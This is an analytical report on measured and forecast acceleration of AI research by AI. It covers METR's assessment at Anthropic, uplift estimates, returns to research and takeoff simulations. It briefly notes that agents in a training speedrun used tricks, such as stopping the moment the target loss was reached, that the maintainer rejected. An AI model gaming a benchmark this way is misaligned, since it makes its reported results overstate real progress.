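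METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1%, which gave it a horizon of $2,300. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks such as stopping training the moment the model reached the target loss, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs".

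The agents progressed quickly at first and then slowed, roughly as the apple-picking model predicts, but the better ones kept gaining a similar amount from each doubling of spending, into the thousands of dollars. The dollar figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If a person needs $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if a person needs $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR's setup also wasted money, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But METR thinks more efficient agents would have reached about the same final speed.

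The test covered only agents working alone, and people working with agents might do much better. It is also already out of date. The Decoder notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The AI company Prime Intellect later compared many agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's test, came 18th. It cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 3,234, which is 8% of the way to 2,600, the lowest number claimed by any human or AI. Another agent got 28% of the way. Agents can evidently improve a good deal within months, so METR's dollar figures are best read as a measurement of models from the first half of 2026.

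### Acceleration in narrow tasks

For the loop to accelerate, AI only has to become better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it useful in the rest of the economy.

Narrow capability may be easier to improve than broad capability because a computer can check much of the work. Broad capability may also need data that better algorithms cannot supply.

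Suppose the growth of algorithmic efficiency accelerates from 100% to 200% a year, but each 1% gain adds only a third as much broad capability as before. Broad capability then grows a third more slowly, even though algorithmic progress is twice as fast. Both can accelerate only if the effect of algorithms on broad capability doesn't shrink as fast as algorithmic progress speeds up.

The separation may not last, because an AI that is good only at improving algorithms might discover a way to learn from very few examples, which later systems could use to learn almost any job. Cunningham and colleagues, however, consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, and expect it to reach mathematics and software well before messier work.

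Public data show some of this unevenness. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares the rate of discovery in several fields before and after January 2026. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Discovery in mathematics probably sped up somewhat. For instance, a mathematician and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of the 18 problems for this century that Stephen Smale listed in 1998. This was a hard problem, so in at least one field where results can be checked, agents can now help solve problems that are far from easy.

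But METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the field that matters most for the loop. It looked at seven long-running efforts, including Stockfish and the NanoGPT speedrun, where results are easy to check, so easy checking alone isn't enough for AI to speed up a field. METR suggests that people may have spent much more on finding security flaws, or that AI may be worse at optimisation relative to people.

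AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. The gains they have announced are modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which reduced total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that work by GPT-5.6 Sol had made its models over 15% more efficient at generating text.

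## What has been measured inside AI companies

If companies keep their best algorithms secret, outsiders cannot tell from public data how much AI is speeding up AI research. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR study the evidence inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the current acceleration comes from AI.

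### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

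Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point on such an index corresponds to a roughly constant percentage gain in effective compute. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, effective compute is growing at 1.9 times its old rate.

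| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from assumptions such as how widely the benchmark tasks vary in difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore good evidence of some acceleration but weak evidence that the rate doubled.

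METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The baseline could also be misleading, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025.

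The result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace was unchanged except for a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, suggested that Mythos Preview might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, in which case progress would later slow again. But Anthropic's newer internal models continued the faster trend and raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

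Even a real doubling in the pace of progress could have causes other than AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and while people still did almost all AI research. A productive new training method had about as large an effect on the index as the effect METR measured.

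### How much of it came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause during 2026. Growth is now 1.9 times the old rate, so if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised growth to about 1.7 times the old rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure in its forecasts.

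Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still could not independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

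Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because METR's reasons for it were redacted. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR kept control over its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered.

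The estimates of algorithmic progress, together with figures on how fast Anthropic's research effort grew, would have been the most useful part for estimating r.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. The finding concerns a company that keeps buying more chips, so it doesn't show whether the acceleration could continue on a fixed stock of hardware.

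Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August 2026, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models from July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

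### From faster models to faster researchers

If models improve twice as fast, researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to growth, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to contribute two thirds. Cotra gets the same range of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. The earlier estimates of algorithmic progress give similar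 results. If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithmic progress has to become 3.3 times as fast if it was threefold a year, or 2.6 times as fast if it was tenfold.

Cotra then estimates how much more labour the faster algorithmic progress would require. She assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour. Progress that is two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. The estimate also assumes that λ is 1 and that experimental compute grew no faster than before. The table shows how much labour other assumptions would require.

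| Assumptions | Labour needed for twice the algorithmic progress | For three times |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's: equal weights, λ = 1, compute on its old trend | 4 times | 9 times |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 8 times | 27 times |
| Equal weights, but λ = 0.6 | 10 times | 39 times |
| Experimental compute rises as much as labour | 2 times | 3 times |

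With equal weights and a σ of 0.5, adding labour can at most double the speed of progress. So if AI labour alone made Anthropic's algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, σ must also be above 0.5.

Finally, research has diminishing returns, and faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows about as fast as before, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of acceleration, the uplift today may be about tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

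She uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including reading, thinking and talking to each other. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because they would duplicate each other's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea, which it calls serial labour acceleration, and says it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was then providing even a fourfold speed-up in this sense.

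### Twelvefold, or two and a half

In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with her own estimate. The figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate could also be anywhere from 4 to 39, so many other poll results would have agreed with it too.

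People also tend to report larger gains in speed than in value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median reported speed-up was threefold, but the same people put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4-fold to twofold (METR, 2026). If Anthropic's staff answered the same way, 12 is too high. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

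The amount of code that staff produce gives a lower estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the average engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect on research by assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a Cobb-Douglas model, eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

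This productivity estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers will have moved time from coding to other tasks, so AI must have made coding more than eight times as fast to produce the extra code. At a σ of 0.5, coding would be 23 times as fast and researchers 2.75 times as productive. If the two are good substitutes, researchers will have spent more time on coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same output. At a σ of 2, coding would be 4.8 times as fast and researchers 2.9 times as productive.

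It matters more whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 experiment, open-source developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar tasks when they could use AI. Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 after adjusting for this and for AI helping most with unimportant code. His overall estimate is about 2.5. He adds that AI probably helps with other tasks too, which would raise it.

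Cotra calculates that 2.5 times the labour makes algorithmic progress about 1.6 times as fast, and overall progress only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Better models since the spring could explain some of the gap between this and a doubling. The researchers could also have had more chips for their experiments.

### Credit for the chips

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that faster growth in research compute probably contributed to the company's faster progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so a company has a strong reason to give them more chips.

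He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI multiplies labour and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase in progress, measured in doublings, and compute for 45%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, Tadepalli then applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaving 20% for other causes.

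The 44% depends on the company being able to buy each extra chip at the same cost as the last. Tadepalli admits that this is probably false, since Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and customers. If chips get more expensive as Anthropic uses more of them, the company would expand research compute by less, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold.

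The calculation also assumes that Anthropic moved its compute quickly. Slower adjustment would restore the 80%, but only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe. A labour weight of about 90% would also restore it, but Epoch AI's figures on company spending suggest the weight is below 55%. If the weight were one third, AI's share would be only 27%.

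There is little direct evidence on how Anthropic's research compute grew. One researcher told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that more compute would have been useful. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, puts total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but these totals include chips for serving customers. The figures show fast growth, whereas Tadepalli's objection requires research compute to have grown faster than it did before October 2025.

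Part of the dispute is about what counts as a contribution from AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the gains from extra compute, because the chips were so useful only when AI helped researchers use them. That is reasonable for estimating how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, but misleading for a software intelligence explosion, where the company couldn't add chips.

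If research compute rose as much as labour did, Anthropic would need only two to three times the labour to make two to three times the algorithmic progress, ignoring diminishing returns. That smaller uplift fits Kwa's estimate and METR's survey much better than a tenfold one, although the estimate and the survey both predate the models Anthropic's staff used in October. On present evidence, a large increase in research compute seems at least as likely as a tenfold uplift.

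### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, which had similar tools, reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

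The company's chief gave a different impression a few weeks later. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, a November 2026 article in The News International, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He used the term for AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements can be true if ideas are getting harder to find and AI makes up for it, since capability could then grow at a steady rate while AI does more of the work. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains since the October report. Without numbers, his statement is weak evidence of an acceleration, but it makes the October report weaker evidence that AI contributed little.

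Anthropic has tried to measure AI's part in the work more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

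A 26% share does not necessarily mean a large speed-up. If AI took over 26% of a fixed mix of tasks and changed nothing else, the same staff could complete about 1.35 times as much work, since they would do only 74% of it themselves. Most of the uplift would then have to come from the other 74% of tasks, where people lead and AI helps.

OpenAI's best-known figure measures how much its researchers use AI. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the share of research compute used to run AI coding systems for the company's staff grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started below 1% to grow that much. This growth shows that researchers found the tools worth the compute they used, but not how much faster the company's models improved.

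### Discoveries outside the companies

METR's August 2026 study of public discoveries looked at results instead of use, and found a sharp acceleration only for software vulnerabilities.

The sharp acceleration looks smaller among vulnerabilities that are severe or known to have been exploited. Mozilla's Firefox browser had 210 disclosed flaws in 2025 and 342 by early August 2026, and Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. But METR found that the most severe categories generally grew less than the rest. One security firm counted 45% more new vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. The 10% figure may still rise, because exploitation often comes months after disclosure.

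In mathematics, the number of new combinatorics papers posted online roughly doubled between January and July 2026, though more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. From 2019 to 2025, just under two problems a year were solved from the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. METR counted two that AI helped to solve, at least in part, after he last updated the list in December 2025. METR also quotes Anthropic's account of its work on the Riemann hypothesis, in which an employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to try the problem and left the mathematical choices to it.

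The algorithms METR examined show no such change. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change to its main version for which a language model is credited made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13% faster in its 2024 release and 0.6% faster in the next. Progress on the NanoGPT speedrun was slow in early 2025 but has been steady since September, and METR thinks unacknowledged use of AI could be part of the reason.

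METR calls this something of a puzzle, because researchers had shown that a simple, cheap AI system could set records on several optimisation problems. Anthropic's acceleration makes it more puzzling, since its researchers also work mostly on optimisation. Part of the explanation may be that public projects such as Stockfish are old and their volunteers have little money for AI agents. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to affect AI research as it has mathematics, because AI has improved quickly in areas where it can check results. METR's data on algorithms are a reason for some doubt, though they end in August.

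### Why the figures differ so much

The main figures range from no change to 100-fold, but most of them measure different parts of the feedback loop.

| Who | What changed | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Share of research compute that runs AI coding systems | 100-fold in six months |
| Anthropic | Staff's estimate of their own speed | 12-fold |
| Anthropic | Code per engineer | 8-fold |
| Anthropic | Share of research that AI leads | from under 1% to 26% |
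| Anthropic | Growth rate of its capability index | 1.9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | Growth rate of its capability index | no significant change |
| Public projects | Rate of improvement in algorithms | no clear change |

An increase in inputs usually produces a smaller increase in results. A researcher's first AI agent helps more than the hundredth, much of the extra code has little value, faster researchers still wait for experiments, and algorithms are only one source of better models. An eightfold increase in code is therefore compatible with only a doubling in the rate of improvement. In Greenblatt's formula, Kwa's 2.8-fold uplift raises the pace of research by a factor of only 1.8.

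That does not explain the difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because both companies tracked a capability index. The indices may contain different benchmarks, and Anthropic's comparison starts from a slow period. If the true figure for Anthropic is near 1.3, the lower end of METR's range, errors in the two indices could explain the difference. If it is 2 or more, Anthropic probably has better tools, uses them more, or has increased its research compute faster. Neither company has published enough data for outsiders to tell which.

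The gap between companies and public projects is easier to understand. Companies can spend far more on AI agents, have better unreleased models and can choose problems with many unexplored ideas. Better training data also raises a capability index but would not appear in a record of faster algorithms.

### What a year of acceleration shows about r

Estimating r from Anthropic's acceleration requires knowing how much extra research effort produced it. Cotra's figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that labour and experimental compute have equal weight, λ is 1, compute stays on its old trend, algorithms used to improve threefold a year, and the faster pace due to AI has lasted six months. A 12-fold uplift in labour then raises research effort to about 3.5 times its old trend. If algorithmic progress is only twice as fast, the growing difficulty of finding ideas must have offset the remaining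 factor of 1.7. Algorithms are also 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, so β and r are both 1.

| Speed of algorithmic progress, relative to before | r if uplift is 10-fold | r if uplift is 12-fold | r if uplift is 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 21 | 7.6 | 2.8 |

A larger uplift means a lower r, because the company needed more effort for the same result. If staff are right that AI makes them many times as fast, a doubling of progress is a smaller return than it seems. The data constrain r only loosely, since all of the uplifts and speeds in the table are plausible given what METR and Cotra report, yet they give values of r from below 1 to far above any earlier estimate. Faster growth in research compute would change every value.

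Knowing r exactly would not be enough to tell whether the loop sustains itself. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2, and AI has just made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast.

In one case, AI multiplies each researcher's work once, by a fixed amount, while staff and chips keep growing as before. The difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the company can expand. After six months, progress is only 1.8 times as fast as before the boost, and it keeps slowing towards the old rate.

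In the other case, AI does all the research, and each gain in efficiency adds more AI labour. The loop is above the threshold, so progress speeds up from 2.5 to 2.9 times the old rate over the same six months.

If algorithms supplied half of the growth in effective compute before the acceleration, Anthropic's models would now be improving about 1.4 times as fast as before in the first case and 1.95 times as fast in the second. Both figures fall within the range of 1.3 to 3 that would not have surprised METR. Brinsa reports that the newest internal models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump in scores. But a one-time jump in research effort also raises the trend for a while, so this evidence is weaker than it might seem.

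After another six months, the gap between the two cases would widen to roughly 1.3 against 2.2. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with little room left for higher scores, so the gap may still be hard to detect. If Anthropic also published its research compute and a better measure of uplift, outsiders could estimate whether each new ECI point increases research effort by more than the roughly 15% that a self-sustaining loop would need.

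## What the returns imply for the speed and size of takeoff

Forecasting takeoff from r also requires a starting pace, a separate value of λ and a point at which algorithms stop improving. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared. But in the Jones model, reaching that speed takes roughly three to eight years with the same values of r, a λ of 0.6 and a starting pace of threefold a year.

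### A simulation of full automation

Forethought's 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, supplies the missing quantities. It starts when an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips after that. Better software gives it more research labour, which produces better software. Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values from these ranges:

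| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, counting only labour | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λ times labour's weight | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input determines how much extra labour helps at a given moment. At 0.3, doubling the labour makes progress 23% faster.

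Davidson and Houlden base one estimate of the initial speed-up on a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour has a weight of one half and λ is 0.6. Having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, because many of them duplicate each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it multiplies the speed of progress by a further 5.5, for a total of 15. Five AI researchers in a survey gave estimates equivalent to about 10 for software. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

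The factor of 15 also assumes that labour can substitute for experiments fairly well, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. If σ were 0.83, the same workforce would make progress about 7.5 times as fast, and if it were 0.5, only twice as fast. The range of 2 to 32 therefore covers much of the disagreement about experimental compute. But the simulation keeps σ at 1 afterwards. With a lower σ, each further doubling of labour would help less than the last.

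r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there. With all inputs at their medians, software progress starts at eight times its recent pace, peaks at about ten times, and then slows.

Davidson and Houlden express the results in years of recent AI progress, which includes progress from both chips and software. They assume software supplied half of that progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as usual.

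| Progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress, about the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT, is a thousandfold increase, and six years is a millionfold increase. Greenblatt estimates that a millionfold increase might give a company 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. Davidson and Houlden do not expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI discovers a fundamentally new approach.

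### Which input matters most

The next table shows the most progress made in any 12 months, measured in years of progress at the recent pace, for nine combinations of r and the initial speed-up. The values come from the simulation's formulas, with the other two inputs set to their medians.

| r at the start | Initial speed-up of 2 | Initial speed-up of 8 | Initial speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
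| 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 2.4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

At an r of 0.6, even a 32-fold initial speed-up doesn't produce three years of progress in one. At 2.4, even a twofold speed-up produces nine years' worth, though progress takes several months to build up first. The initial speed-up decides the outcome only when r is close to 1. The main result is therefore close to a restatement of Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, which is why the 57% chance of three years of progress in one almost equals the 58% chance, under their assumptions, that r starts above 1.

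That estimate depends on several judgements. For example, using Chan and colleagues' lower value for better training gives a median r of only 0.6. If the range around the median stayed equally wide, the chance that r starts above 1 would be 27%, and the chance of three years of progress in one year would fall to about the same level.

Data from AI companies also suggest that Davidson and Houlden's median may be high. An r of 1.2 for labour alone, with labour given a weight of one half, corresponds to an r of 2.4 for labour and compute together. The growth of staff, chips and algorithmic efficiency at AI companies suggests a value between 1 and 2. The two figures are not fully comparable, because only the first allows for AI researchers becoming more capable. But without a similar allowance, the company figures imply a return to labour of 0.5 to 1, and the feedback loop fades.

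Davidson and Houlden also tested two changes to the model. Allowing time to train each new generation from scratch made almost no difference, because the company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In the second version, AI's contribution grows gradually from a 10% boost to its full size over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year stays about the same, at 59%, while the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 18% to 32%. The increase probably comes from the more favourable inputs they chose for this version, in which r has a median of 1.7 and the limits are further away.

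The gradual version fits more recent evidence. Cotra estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's algorithms improve two to three times as fast, even though people still do much of the research. Part of the eightfold speed-up has therefore probably happened, so the remaining jump at full automation should be smaller.

### How much better software could get

Davidson and Houlden estimate the limits of software by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning, and suppose that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10^28. Training would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match a person. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to a million times.

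They then ask how far human learning is from the best possible. The brain has about 10^14 connections, but at one piece of data per second it takes in only about 10^9 pieces in 30 years. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model should be trained on about 20 pieces of text per parameter, so by that standard the brain is far too large for its training data. If the same rule applied to brains, a better-balanced system could match a brain using roughly 30,000 times less computation.

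Other gains could come from studying only relevant material, having better teachers and using learning methods that biology cannot support. AI systems might also share what they have learned directly instead of putting it into words. Multiplying all the estimates gives a further improvement of 10^4 to 10^14 times. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10^10 because some gains may overlap. Together with the gap between AI and human learning, this leaves room for software to become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient.

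This is the least certain part of the simulation. Chinchilla scaling describes transformers, and there is no strong reason to expect the brain to follow it. The figure for lifetime learning also leaves out what evolution contributed to the brain. If a newborn's brain already contains much of what AI has to learn from scratch, the first gap is smaller than it looks.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the gains they consider possible are far larger than anyone has measured. They mention a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. The 700-fold reduction in training time from 2019 to 2026 is larger but still well short of a million-fold.

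The limits matter less than r for forecasting the first year's progress. With the other inputs at their medians, moving the limits from 6 to 16 years' worth of progress away raises the first year's progress from about 3.3 to 5.1 years' worth. The limits matter most for extreme outcomes. If software can only improve by another eight years' worth, it cannot make ten years' worth of progress in one year, however high r is.

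### Models that predict dates

Davidson and Houlden start from full automation and do not predict when it will happen. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model also covered the years before full automation. It tracked spending on chips, hardware research and software research, used separate returns for hardware and software, and assumed that AI would automate cognitive tasks gradually. Its central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The model is now mainly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models and useful coding agents.

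The most detailed current forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid takeoff. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI first automates coding, then learns research taste (judgement about which experiments are worth running), and finally surpasses people at research. Much as in the Jones model, returns to research determine how much research effort improves software. But the predicted dates also depend heavily on how quickly research taste improves, since better taste makes every experiment more productive.

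The predictions have changed a good deal within a year. At first, the new model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's *AI 2027* model had, largely because it assumed AI would help less before that point. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knew how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains this method.

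METR's findings at Anthropic then surprised Lifland and colleagues, who take them to mean that AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They all now expect AI to surpass a team of the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

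| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |

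These methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them use data from the same company. Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate could also mislead, because a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that happened might have the wrong structure. If so, its few matching runs don't reliably predict what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the acceleration to have been 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

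A small change to the assumption about taste moves the dates much further. In *AI Takeoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ronbodkin (2026) distinguishes two kinds of research judgement. One is knowing whether an improvement in a small experiment will hold in a large one, which a company can check and train for. The other is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check.

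If both improve as fast as research taste does in the AI Futures Model, AI surpasses experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If the second kind improves a sixth as fast, that happens in February 2029. Nobody has measured how fast the second kind improves, so this link could matter as much as r.

Simpler assumptions can produce later dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In its median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most runs, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035 and research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold, even without an AI whose research taste far exceeds any person's. The forecast dates from February 2026, before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic.

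### Loops that accelerate only together

A software loop that fades on its own can still be part of a larger loop that accelerates. Suppose a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.6% improvement. On their own, these gains shrink each round and add up to 2.5%, including the first 1%. Now suppose chips have an equally weak loop, and each 1% gain in either software or chips also improves the other by 0.5%. A 1% gain in both then leads to a further 1.1% gain in both, and the next round brings 1.21%, so progress accelerates.

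Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which research and automation in one part raise the productivity of research in others. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which better technology raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if all the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

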